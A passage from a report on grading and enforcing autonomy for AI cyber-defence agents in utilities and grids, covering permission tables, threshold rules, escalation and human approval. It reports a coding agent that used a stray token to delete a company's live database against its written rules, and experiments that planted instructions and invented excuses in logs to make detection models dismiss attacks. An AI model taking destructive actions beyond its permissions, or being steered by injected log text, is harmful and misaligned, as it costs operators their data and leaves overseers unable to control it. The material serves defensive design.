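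### The dispute over single numbers

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single scale from human control to full automation wrongly implies that a designer must give up some of one to get more of the other, so he proposes a separate axis for each. Suppose two agents both isolate machines within a second and then inform the analyst. One shows its evidence and lets the analyst release the machine with a click, while the other sends a short message and a technician has to reverse the isolation. Both are at level 7 on the ten-level scale, but the first gives people much more control.

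Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected, as Shneiderman notes. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the levels attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development.

Some researchers hoped that levels of automation would at least predict how well people work with it. The usual prediction is that more automation improves results while the software works, but makes people slower to notice and correct its failures because they lose track of events. David Kaber of North Carolina State University questioned the assumptions behind models that make this prediction in a journal issue on the subject. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism and reported that the models had been of little use for predicting performance in complex process control. Much of the evidence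 supporting the models came from laboratory tasks with students.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the model he helped to create, arguing that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan was less hopeful and doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence comes from process control, which is closer than a student experiment to the work of a power station or waterworks, so it should carry more weight with an operator. A level doesn't measure how quickly the operator's own night shift would notice a wrongly isolated machine.

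An agent's autonomy level does not show how well it does its job. Feng and colleagues point out that a capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while a weak one may work alone on a simple task. Zheng and colleagues therefore grade capability separately, from C1 to C5. An agent's capability limits how much autonomy the company will consider giving it, but the company need not give a capable agent any. Autonomy and capability are harder to separate in testing because most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) observe in *Defining AI Agents*.

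Most scales also leave out how much harm an agent could do. Zheng and colleagues compare an agent that saves changes to a code repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to a chemical process, where they may not be able to undo the result. Both agents could act alone under the same kind of supervision.

Defenders of simple scales answer that organisations need something they can use. Zheng and colleagues criticise scales that merge capability with permission, but they still settled on five levels because lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to apply them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the driving levels as evidence that such a scale can be a basis for regulation and industry practice. California, for example, has used them to define which test vehicles need a permit. The levels also help to correct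 misleading names. Shneiderman complains that Tesla's "Autopilot" sounds more capable than it is, but a regulator can tell from the label "Level 2" that the driver has to keep watching the road.

Buyers of security software could benefit in the same way. Before spending weeks on testing, a hospital could reject products that can't be set to wait for approval. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, so that buyers wouldn't have to rely on the vendor's description. The NRC says higher levels may require greater regulatory scrutiny, so an authority can also use an agent's level to help decide which systems to examine first.

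These are good reasons to have a simple scale, but the comparison with driving is limited. Every car on the scale does the same job, and a serious mistake at speed is dangerous in any of them. A defence agent, by contrast, may read a log one minute and disconnect a controller the next. A single level can help a buyer draw up a shortlist or an authority plan its inspections, but it isn't enough to authorise everything the agent might do.

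### A level for each action on each system

The SAE driving standard partly addresses this problem by assigning a level to the feature in use rather than to the whole car. A car may have a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams and a Level 2 one for other roads. An operator can likewise give an agent one level for isolating office laptops and another for control-room workstations.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) does something similar for agents that manage cloud software. It grades four kinds of action in three environments: development, where programmers experiment; staging, where they test a release; and production, which serves real users. Reading is automatic in all three. An agent may change things freely in development, must notify people in staging and needs approval in production. Deletion needs approval in development and staging and is forbidden in production. The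 same agent therefore has different levels of autonomy depending on the action and the environment, even though its skills don't change.

Finner and colleagues' demonstration shows why the same action may need different levels of autonomy on neighbouring systems. Their program uses a main component and a simpler backup to display a vehicle's route, and regularly restarts each to clear any malicious code. It can restart the backup without asking while the user relies on the main component. Before restarting the main component, it shows a countdown with buttons to restart immediately or postpone, and switches to the backup. If the user is already relying on the backup, its restart should wait.

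*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) matches types of agent to individual tasks in a NIST cybersecurity framework. It uses assisted, augmented and autonomous levels, but Malatji has not tested the scheme in live environments. Classifying by task alone is too coarse for an operator of physical equipment, because isolating a machine that prints invoices counts as the same task as isolating one that controls a turbine.

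A useful entry lists the action, the system, and who detects, decides, acts and can stop or reverse the action. The entry for an office laptop might read that the agent isolates the machine on its own and the analyst on duty can release it. For a control-room workstation, it might read that the agent prepares the isolation but the shift supervisor must approve it. Either entry can include a number for reference, as long as it also names the scale.

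An operator that sets an autonomy level for each kind of action on each machine would need 3,000 entries for six kinds of action and 500 machines. If it can sort the machines into eight groups where each action has similar consequences, it needs only 48. Some schemes go further and tie the level directly to a system's criticality. Even then, a machine with an unusual role needs its own entry.

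## Matching autonomy to the system and the action

The water utility has graded five systems and six defensive actions. To turn these grades into instructions for its agent, it gives each combination one of four permissions:

- Act alone: the agent carries out the action, and staff check a sample of its records afterwards.
- Act under supervision: the agent acts and immediately alerts a named person, who can reverse the action. This puts a human on the loop.
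- Ask first: the agent prepares the action and waits for that person's approval. This puts a human in the loop.
- Never: the agent has no access that would let it carry out the action, even with approval.

The utility first sets the agent's autonomy according to the risk of taking a given action on a given system. The agent may take low-risk actions alone and moderate-risk actions under supervision, but it must ask before taking a high-risk one. The managers responsible for each system then change any result that doesn't make sense.

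| Action | Office laptops | Billing | Data server | Pumping control | Chlorine shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising an analyst | Act alone | Act alone | Act alone | Act alone | Act alone |
| Blocking an outside address | Act alone | Act alone | Act alone | Act under supervision | Not applicable |
| Isolating a machine | Act alone | Act alone | Act under supervision | Ask first | Ask first |
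| Revoking a credential | Act alone | Act under supervision | Act under supervision | Ask first | Never |
| Installing a patch | Act under supervision | Ask first | Act under supervision | Ask first | Never |
| Changing controller logic | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Never | Never |

The pumping column also applies to the station controllers, the two maintenance laptops that connect to them, and any office account that opens the pumping-control screens.

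### The contested cells

The billing system has a moderate overall rating because it holds customer data, but isolating it is less risky than that rating suggests. Isolating it by mistake would inconvenience the billing team, while an hour's delay during a real attack could let an intruder copy every customer's bank details. The agent may therefore isolate the system without asking. It has to ask before patching it, because a failed patch could force staff to restore an old copy of the database and lose records of recent payments.

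On the pumping-control server, the utility does not let the agent block the text-message service that carries alarms. The agent may block the server's other outside connections under supervision, because the server can run for hours without them.

The managers disagree most about isolating the pumping-control server. An intruder there could burst a main within minutes, whereas a mistaken isolation would take hours to affect customers. This favours letting the agent act. But crews can't run every station by hand once the pumps stop, and a heatwave leaves much less time to correct a mistake. The table's "ask first" entry covers an isolation that lasts until someone lifts it. A 20-minute isolation that ends automatically is a different action and needs its own entry.

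Cutting the chlorine shutdown's link to the control room is only a moderate risk, so the starting rule would allow it under supervision. But the link only carries readings out, so cutting it would not keep an intruder away from the shutdown, and the utility loses little by waiting for the process safety manager. The one-way link also prevents an agent elsewhere on the network from changing the shutdown's credentials, software or logic, and the utility does not want to build a connection that would allow this.

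Changing a pump controller's logic is high-risk, which would normally mean "ask first". The utility chose "never" because an approver would have only a few minutes to check a new program against the real plant, and a pump could run dry before anyone noticed an error. An "ask first" rule would also require giving the agent access to change the logic, which an intruder could misuse.

### A rule for acting without waiting

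A short calculation can help determine how likely an attack must be before the agent should act without waiting for a person, which the table doesn't show. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, D the extra loss from waiting if the alert is real, and C the loss from acting on a false alert.

If the agent acts at once, the utility loses C when the alert is false, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If the agent waits, the utility loses D when the alert is real, so the expected loss is p × D. Acting at once is better when

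(1 − p) × C < p × D,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + D).

Losses that occur either way cancel out. For example, isolating the pumping-control server during a real attack also stops the pumps, but the duty engineer would have ordered the same isolation a little later. The rule assumes that the engineer would decide correctly, approving the action if the attack is real and refusing it if not.

To estimate p, suppose that one in every 1,000 events the detector examines belongs to an attack. The detector flags 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, so p is about 9 percent.

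The costs below are also invented.

| | Office laptop | Pumping-control server |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from acting on a false alert (C) | £200 | £500,000 |
| Extra loss from waiting during a real attack (D) | £20,000 | £250,000 |
| Probability needed to act at once | About 1% | About 67% |
| Expected loss from acting at once when p is 9% | £182 | £455,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting when p is 9% | £1,800 | £22,500 |

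The same alert therefore justifies isolating the laptop immediately but not the server, consistent with the table of permissions. The utility still benefits overall, even though roughly ten of every eleven laptop isolations will be mistakes.

Reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the duty engineer approves one false alert in ten and dismisses one real alert in ten, and each dismissed attack on the server costs £2 million. This makes waiting for review less attractive, so the probability needed to act at once falls from 67 to about 51 percent. The utility could respond by giving the agent more freedom or by improving the reviews. Ghanem (2026) proposes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, because people who read it first tend to adopt its assumptions.

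More evidence can raise p. If a second detector is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, both will flag 98 of the 100 attacks but only about ten harmless events. An alert from both is then real 91 percent of the time, which is enough to isolate the server. But detectors that read the same logs, or use similar AI models, may make the same mistakes. If both flag 100 harmless events instead of ten, the figure drops to about 50 percent, too low to justify isolation. Ghanem suggests measuring this problem for an AI that writes code and one that checks it, by comparing how often both fail with how often both would fail if their failures were independent. An operator could make the same comparison for two detectors' false alarms.

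It is often easier to make the action cheaper. A mistaken isolation that ends after 20 minutes, before the pumps stop, might cost only £5,000, counting staff time and the small risk that reconnection fails. If D is still £250,000, the agent needs a probability of only 2 percent. The utility could then let it act under supervision on an ordinary alert, but the duty engineer would have to decide within the 20 minutes, or the intruder would regain the connection.

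More elaborate models lead to rules of the same form. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), Hammar and Stadler treat intrusion prevention as a series of decisions about when to stop waiting and act, and show that the best strategies use thresholds. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) suggests using such strategies to decide when software should respond automatically or call a person.

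### Where the rule fails

Operators rarely know p, which depends on how rare attacks are. The 9 percent in the example rests on an assumed attack rate. If only one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, p falls to about 1 percent, and even isolating the laptop has about as much expected harm as benefit.

An agent's own confidence is a poor guide to how much autonomy it should have. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models on alerts from a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The small models Canale trained for the task output 90 percent confidence for every answer, including the wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a fast Google model, had a Brier score of 0.25 for its confidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering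 50 percent gives 0.25. Gemini 4 did better, at 0.18.

An operator can instead count how many past alerts of each kind were real, but the count has to come from its own network. When Canale let a model contain suspected attacks automatically, the model took 16 actions a day, and only two of them hit harmless activity. So 88 percent of the actions were correct, which is above the 67 percent needed for the pumping-control server. But the simulation contained 73 attacks in a day and a half. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless look-alikes just as common, only about 7 percent of the actions would be correct.

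The costs can be just as uncertain. *Survivor* (2019), which describes a system for keeping computers running after an intrusion, assumes that operators lack the asset values and attack history needed to calculate costs in money. So it grades the cost of each response in words such as "low" or "high", which are less precise but easier for staff to supply honestly.

Average costs can be misleading when catastrophes are rare. Suppose 99 out of 100 mistaken isolations of the pumping-control server cost £1,000 each, and the other coincides with a large fire and costs £50 million. The average is about £500,000, as in the example. But an operator that had made 50 such mistakes would have a 61 percent chance of never having had the £50 million loss. It might put C at £1,000 and let the agent act whenever p exceeded 0.4 percent. Even with the right average, a small utility may not survive a £50 million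 loss, so it has good reason to be more cautious than the rule. The same problem can affect D if one delay in a hundred ends in disaster.

When lives are at risk, the calculation would require the utility to put a price on a death, and a large enough financial loss could then justify an action that might kill someone. The utility therefore excludes actions that could disable a safety system from the calculation. This doesn't settle cases where waiting could also kill. In principle, an operator could measure both C and D in expected deaths, since the units cancel. If a hospital expected one death per 10,000 mistaken isolations of a system and one per 1,000 delayed responses to real attacks, it should isolate the system once p exceeded about 9 percent. Few hospitals could estimate either number well enough to rely on the answer.

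Finally, an attacker can provoke a damaging response. Someone who wants the pumps to stop could attack the pumping-control server as noisily as possible. The alert would be real and p would be close to 100 percent, so the agent would isolate the server, which would stop the pumps. The rule fails here because it counts C only when an alert is false. Some researchers have included the attacker's choices in the calculation. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016), for example, sets detection thresholds by assuming that the attacker will respond to them as effectively as possible. A simpler safeguard is to require approval for any action that could by itself cause an outcome the operator has called unacceptable, however certain the agent is.

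Attackers can also influence the agent's estimate of p by writing text into the logs. Canale planted instructions such as "classify as benign" in the records of simulated attacks. Gemini 4 did not obey them and correctly classed the cases as malicious, but an attacker could presumably plant similar text in a healthy machine's records to get that machine isolated. Plausible excuses hid attacks better than instructions did. An automated attacker that invented maintenance tickets and routine-sounding program names got flash-lite to dismiss 56 percent of the attacks that flash-lite had previously caught, within eight attempts each. Gemini 4 dismissed 17 percent within four attempts.

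### Two published schemes

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches four kinds of human oversight to tasks in critical infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen write mainly about robots and drones, but their criteria also suit software. They assign full automation to routine operation and to physical stabilisation that people are too slow to perform. A person supervises maintenance and other steady operations, and a person must approve high-consequence steps such as restoring or reconfiguring a service. In a crisis nobody anticipated, people set the goals and limits, and the AI works only within them. For water systems, they recommend supervision of routine inspections and approval of any intervention that affects safety or continuity of service.

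Laurent Goujon of IBM France has a scheme for large organisations' computer systems. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, sets out a model called AAM/5C, published in October, with five levels:

- At Level 0, the system triggers no actions.
- At Level 1, a person starts scripts that carry out recurring tasks.
- At Level 2, the system recommends actions from a fixed catalogue and a person decides.
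- At Level 3, it carries out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision and refers anything outside its domain to a person.
- At Level 4, it also carries out high-criticality actions within a limited domain.

Every autonomous action must be reversible within five minutes, counted from when the problem is detected to when the previous state is restored. If it isn't, a person has to decide, however minor the action. A separate program must also check each action against written policy, so the AI that proposes an action can't authorise it. If that program is unavailable, the agent can still take some low- and moderate-criticality actions that the program had authorised in advance, but no high-criticality ones.

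| Situation | Sharma and Pursiainen | Goujon |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and easily reversed | A person supervises, or the system acts alone | The system acts from Level 3 |
| High consequence, reversible in five minutes | A person approves | The system may act at Level 4 |
| High consequence, not reversible | A person approves | A person approves |
| Response needed in milliseconds | The system acts alone, with safeguards | Outside the model |
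| Situation that nobody planned for | People set goals and limits | The system refuses and refers it to a person |

Both schemes support the utility's decision to require approval before an open-ended isolation of the pumping-control server. Sharma and Pursiainen would require it because the action affects continuity of service. Under Goujon's model, the action fails the five-minute test because the duty engineer needs 20 minutes to decide that reconnection is safe. The schemes differ on high-consequence actions that staff can reverse quickly, which Goujon's model eventually allows the software to take without approval.

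Goujon's test is easier to apply because it uses a number, but it is designed for computers. An operator of physical equipment would have to apply the five-minute limit to the process as well as the software, and many actions that pass in an office would then fail. The model also excludes isolated industrial networks that don't use internet protocols, so it doesn't cover some of the equipment a waterworks depends on.

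Neither scheme comes with evidence that it reduces harm. Sharma and Pursiainen draw theirs from earlier research, standards and law. Goujon labels the five minutes and the model's other performance figures as targets, not measurements.

### The conflict between speed and consequence

Sharma and Pursiainen use high consequence to justify both human approval and full automation. They want a person to approve decisions where an error could cause major harm, but they want full automation to prevent cascading power failures because people are too slow. A mistake while trying to stop a cascading failure could also cause major harm, so the same decision meets both criteria.

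Official guidance tends to favour approval. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends human review or approval of high-impact actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) summarises the advice more strictly, as mandatory approval for high-risk actions. The difference matters in an attack, because a review can take place after the agent has acted. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as the current default, although many expected a move towards supervision. One interviewee supported approval in the energy industry and wanted to relax it gradually as confidence in the system grew.

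The case for human approval is strongest in unfamiliar situations. A person may know that a contractor is on site, or that a reservoir is empty for cleaning, when nothing in the agent's data shows it. Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that AI performs badly in crises unlike anything in its training, but they acknowledge that people in a crisis suffer from stress and too much information.

Human approval is useless if it comes too late. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) calls for stricter human control where risk is higher, and would have a person confirm or directly control collision avoidance in an autonomous vehicle. But a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres each second, so it could hit the obstacle before the person had read the request for approval.

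The threshold rule helps explain the disagreement. High consequence can mean that a mistaken action would do great harm, which raises C, or that a delay would, which raises D. If both are ten times as large, C / (C + D) stays the same. The size of the possible harm is therefore not enough to justify either requiring human approval or automating the action. An operator has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from waiting for a person.

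Ghanem deals with this more directly, using five criteria: consequence, reversibility, urgency, whether an independent check exists, and whether attackers can shape the agent's information. If harm will occur before a competent person can review the case, the operator cannot rely on approval and must either let the agent act within limits set in advance or not automate the action. Ghanem allows the agent to isolate a live server without approval only if staff have tested automatic restoration. Otherwise a person must approve. The agent may not take an urgent, high-consequence action that nobody can reverse or independently check. The operator then accepts the harm that may occur before a person responds, or finds another way to prevent it.

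In Canale's simulation, when a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 of the 73 attacks, in a median time of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment cut the median to 8.9 minutes and human reviews from 76 a day to six, but it contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model could also dismiss alerts without human review and dismissed some real attacks. Letting an agent contain attacks but not dismiss alerts might keep much of the speed and miss fewer attacks, but this was not one of the three policies Canale compared.

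### Equipment that already acts in milliseconds

Power grids already automate high-consequence decisions. When a fallen tree causes a short circuit on a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the surge in current and signals a circuit breaker, which typically disconnects the line within about a tenth of a second. This happens without human approval, and few engineers would want to require it.

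The relay meets the conditions of the threshold rule unusually well. It measures a physical quantity, current, which is usually far higher in a short circuit than in normal use, so p is high. Waiting even a few seconds could destroy expensive equipment, so D is large. C is usually modest because operators run the grid so that it can keep working after losing any single line. The relay also has very few possible actions, and engineers can test it by feeding it known currents. A defence agent usually has much weaker evidence and many more possible actions, and its mistakes are harder to predict.

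Even relays make serious errors. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line because its low voltage and high current resembled a fault. The grid was already weak, and losing that line set off a cascade that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Regulators responded by requiring companies to set relays so that heavy loads would not trip them, rather than by asking people to approve each disconnection. Engineers could identify the setting that had caused the problem and correct it in other relays, which would be much harder to do with a language model's judgement.

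Language models are also too slow for control loops that need millisecond responses. The models Canale tested took between a third of a second and about six seconds to assess an alert, and Goujon's target for an autonomous action is one to three seconds. Goujon therefore keeps AI out of these loops, whereas Sharma and Pursiainen would allow it there if the design ensured safety. The use of relays supports fast automation, but not putting an AI agent in charge of it.

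The case for using an agent is stronger when harm develops over seconds or minutes, too fast for a person to review each case but slow enough for a model to assess it. Malware spreading between office laptops is a good example, and isolating a laptop causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. A burst water main can also develop within minutes, but a pressure switch that stops the pump is faster and more predictable than an agent. If such switches reduced the loss from waiting at the pumping-control server from £250,000 to £50,000, the probability needed to justify an open-ended isolation would rise from 67 to 91 percent, giving the utility even more reason to wait for the duty engineer.

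Such equipment protects the plant only if intruders can't tamper with it. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through the plant's network and tried to reprogram them. The attempt was discovered because it made the controllers shut down part of the plant. A pressure switch with no network connection would be immune to that kind of remote attack. It wouldn't detect an intruder who kept the pressure normal and let the reservoirs drain, but that would take hours, long enough for a person to decide what to do.

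## Limits on the agent in operation and referral to a person

A table of permissions alone does not restrain an agent. If the water utility's agent holds a password for the pumping-control server, it can isolate the server even if the table marks that action "ask first". The operator has to decide how long each permission lasts and when the agent must refer a decision to a person, then build those limits into software and equipment the agent cannot change.

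### The autonomy envelope

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, call the written version of these limits an autonomy envelope. It has four parts:

- Permitted actions are the responses the agent may carry out without approval, such as isolating part of a network, slowing traffic or setting up a decoy.
- Forbidden assets are safety-critical controls, such as protective relays, which the agent may never alter automatically except under "emergency authority".
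- Time limits end an autonomous action after a set period unless a person renews it.
- Safe fallback states specify what the agent does if its sensors fail, a limit breaks or its confidence drops.

The water utility's table already covers actions and systems, so the envelope mainly adds time limits and fallback states. An entry for an electricity substation might let the agent block traffic between the maintenance network and the relays for up to 15 minutes. If the agent loses its readings from the substation, it leaves the block in place until the time runs out and takes no new actions.

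Yazdinejad and his co-authors would judge an envelope partly by whether it covers every class of action. Nobody can list everything an agent built on a language model might try, so the envelope is workable only if it forbids every action not on the permitted list. They also want an auditor to be able to trace each action to the policy that authorised it.

### The escalation rule in a substation

An escalation threshold is a condition that, once met, obliges the agent to stop and refer the decision to a person. Yazdinejad and colleagues combine four of them in one rule:

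t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX → refer to a person and restrict the agent.

Here t is elapsed time and T is its limit. The other three limits are τC for the agent's confidence, τR for the estimated risk and τX for the effect on other organisations. Any one of these conditions triggers referral to a person. Certain actions also trigger it, including those that widen a block, deploy deception, approach a safety margin or involve a power line shared with another grid.

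The test case is an invented attack on a substation. A defence system monitors network traffic and equipment readings. It detects what look like malicious commands to the protective relays and classifies them as an attack with high confidence. Within milliseconds, it isolates the affected part of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys. The table below applies the envelope and the triggers to each step.

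| Action | Status | Does a person have to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a network segment | Permitted | Not at first, unless it brings the grid close to a safety margin |
| Rerouting control traffic | Permitted | Yes, if the new route involves another operator |
| Blocking outside addresses | Permitted | Yes, if the block widens or affects another organisation |
| Setting up a decoy | Permitted | Yes |
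| Changing relay settings | Forbidden | Yes, the agent may not do this automatically |

The scheme is inconsistent about decoys because it lists deception both as a permitted action and as a trigger for referral to a person. In the test case, the system sets up its decoys before anyone could have answered a request. An operator that copies the scheme has to choose whether the agent may set up decoys on its own or must refer the decision to a person.

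Suppose a grid company sets the time limit T at 15 minutes, requires 90 percent confidence, accepts at most a 5 percent risk of interrupting supply and allows no effect on other operators. The agent is 95 percent confident and estimates a 2 percent risk that isolating one segment would interrupt supply, so it isolates the segment at once. Four minutes later the intruder appears on another segment. Isolating both would raise the risk to 8 percent, so the agent has to refer the second isolation to a person. Even if the intruder had stayed on the first segment, the agent would have had to refer the case at 15 minutes.

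The rule doesn't settle whether the system then requests authorisation or enters a mode with reduced authority, and the two can lead to different results. While the agent waits for an answer about the second segment, the intruder can keep sending commands to the relays there. It is also unclear what happens to the first isolation when its 15 minutes run out. Ending it reconnects the intruder, but extending it without a person's consent breaks the time limit.

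### Who sets the thresholds and who measures

The thresholds may depend on levels of risk tolerance "established by operators and regulators", but the scheme does not divide that job between them or give any numbers. It also does not define t, which could run from the first alert, from the start of the action or from the last time a person looked at the case. If the agent acts three hours after the first alert to an attack, it has already exceeded a 15-minute limit measured from the alert, but not one measured from the start of the action.

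A grid company could let its control engineers set the risk limit, since they know how much equipment the grid can lose, and let its security team set the confidence limit from its records of past alerts. The company also has to decide who may change a limit during an attack. It is safer to let the duty engineer tighten a limit alone but require a second person to loosen it.

Any one of the four conditions triggers a referral, so errors in each add to the number of unnecessary referrals. If each condition is wrongly met in 5 percent of cases, and the errors are independent, the agent will refer about 19 percent of cases needlessly (1 − 0.95⁴). Yazdinejad and his co-authors propose tracking needless and missed referrals, which would reveal this problem, but the company would need a reviewer to judge afterwards which referrals were needed.

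The condition on confidence works only if the agent is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. The small models that Canale trained reported 90 percent confidence in every answer, so any threshold would pass either all of their answers or none. With a better model, raising the confidence required for automatic containment from 80 to 95 percent only cut actions from 16 to 14 a day and wrongful actions from 2 to 1.3. Canale suggested calculating confidence outside the model's written answer and calibrating it on alerts the model has not seen, but did not test this.

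The agent may also supply the numbers that determine whether it must refer an action to a person. If it underestimates the risk of isolating a machine, it will also fail to refer that action. Separate software can measure elapsed time, look up a machine's criticality rating and check whether an address belongs to another operator, so the company should rely on the agent only for what nothing else can estimate.

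### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent whose limits existed mainly in its instructions deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but the token allowed every operation on the account. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along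 with its backups. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the bookings of customers standing at their counters.

Crane had given the agent written safety rules. When asked afterwards to explain its actions, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact. The rule it quoted is more informative, because it prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent would have had to infer that it also applied to storage volumes. Access rights leave much less to interpretation than written rules do.

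Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had the widest access available. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the company could have limited the token. Crane wrote that every token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have stopped this deletion. But these limits mostly restrict where a token works rather than what it can do, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's storage.

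Railway restored the database after Crane published his account, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. In a notice dated 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also be reversible for 48 hours.

PocketOS is not critical infrastructure, and the agent there was writing code. But a defence agent needs to read widely to do its job, so it is at least as likely to come across a stray credential. In a plant, that might be an engineer's saved password for a pump controller.

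### Limits outside the agent

Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, are "advisory, not enforcing". In their May guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly warn that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. They recommend giving each agent the least access its task requires, issuing short-lived credentials for high-impact actions and having a central program check every request.

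In the substation, an isolation could work like this:

1. The agent asks a separate policy program to isolate a segment. The agent has no password for the firewall.
2. The program checks the agent's identity, the action and the target against the envelope.
3. If the request is within the limits, the program issues a credential that works for this one action and expires after 30 seconds. Otherwise it sends the request to a person.
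4. The firewall isolates the segment and starts its own 15-minute timer.
5. The program records the request and the result in a log that the agent cannot alter.

The program must repeat the check for every request because circumstances change. The May guidance describes a failure in which software checks permissions only at start-up and an intruder later exploits the old approval. Under the guidance, agents must also be unable to change their own privileges.

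The simplest limit is to give the agent no tool that can do damage. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for a university's security team that could call only a fixed set of read-only functions. If an investigation went wrong, the team lost some time but the network was unaffected. An agent that contains attacks needs a few functions that make changes, but the operator can restrict these. For example, an isolation function might accept only machines on an approved list and a duration of no more than 15 minutes.

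Canale's simulation offers some evidence that fixed rules can protect against a model's mistakes, though the model's task was to dismiss false alerts, not to control equipment. The rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, so 102 of the 127 attacks the system had detected reached a person whatever the model concluded. The model could affect only the other 25, and Gemini 4 lost none of them. In three new simulations it lost four. When the same model reviewed every alert without these rules, it lost 12 of 39 detected attacks, although the alerts in that test were also poorer.

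An agent's limits should not depend on another model's uncertain classification of its tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a program that applied a user's rules by having a language model sort software tools by their likely consequences, such as deleting something or spending money. When Yan simulated a ban on each category in turn, the program missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11 percent. A grid company can avoid most of this problem by listing the restricted tools by hand, because it knows its own equipment.

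A policy program is also useless if the agent can bypass it, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website. The company therefore has to search shared folders and old scripts for passwords, and configure its equipment to accept commands only from the program. Official standards for this are at an early stage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* mentions a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation that a NIST centre published in February 2026, but quotes David Soto, head of security at the vendor Trellix, who describes the government's efforts as "barely starting".

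### What the allied guidance requires people to approve

Under the May guidance, system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and they may not delegate that choice to the agent. This rules out a common design in which the agent asks for approval when it is unsure. It also strengthens the case for measuring risk independently of the agent.

A person must approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them. The guidance also recommends "review or approval" wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. This difference in wording probably explains why the two law firms' summaries disagreed on whether approval is mandatory. A person must review and approve any agent's request to delete logs before it goes ahead, which would have stopped the patching agent from cleaning up the firewall logs.

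The checks also depend on the stakes: several agents must agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action needs a person's approval as well. In the substation, a second agent might review a 15-minute isolation of the maintenance network within seconds, while cutting the link to the control centre would also need the shift engineer's approval. As with paired detectors, the second agent adds little if it uses the same model and reads the same logs. The guidance recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but leaves each operator to set the threshold between moderate and high stakes.

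An approval step can let a person change an agent's action as well as accept or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents service lets a person either confirm an action or take over and change its details. An engineer who doubts the evidence for an hour-long isolation, for example, could shorten it to ten minutes.

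### Whether approval catches mistakes

Yan's main experiment tested how well people supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, watched a simulated assistant take 18 actions during a day of emails and travel. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

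| Group | Participants | Share of unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 34 | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 44 | 46% |
| Wrote their own rules first | 35 | 67% |

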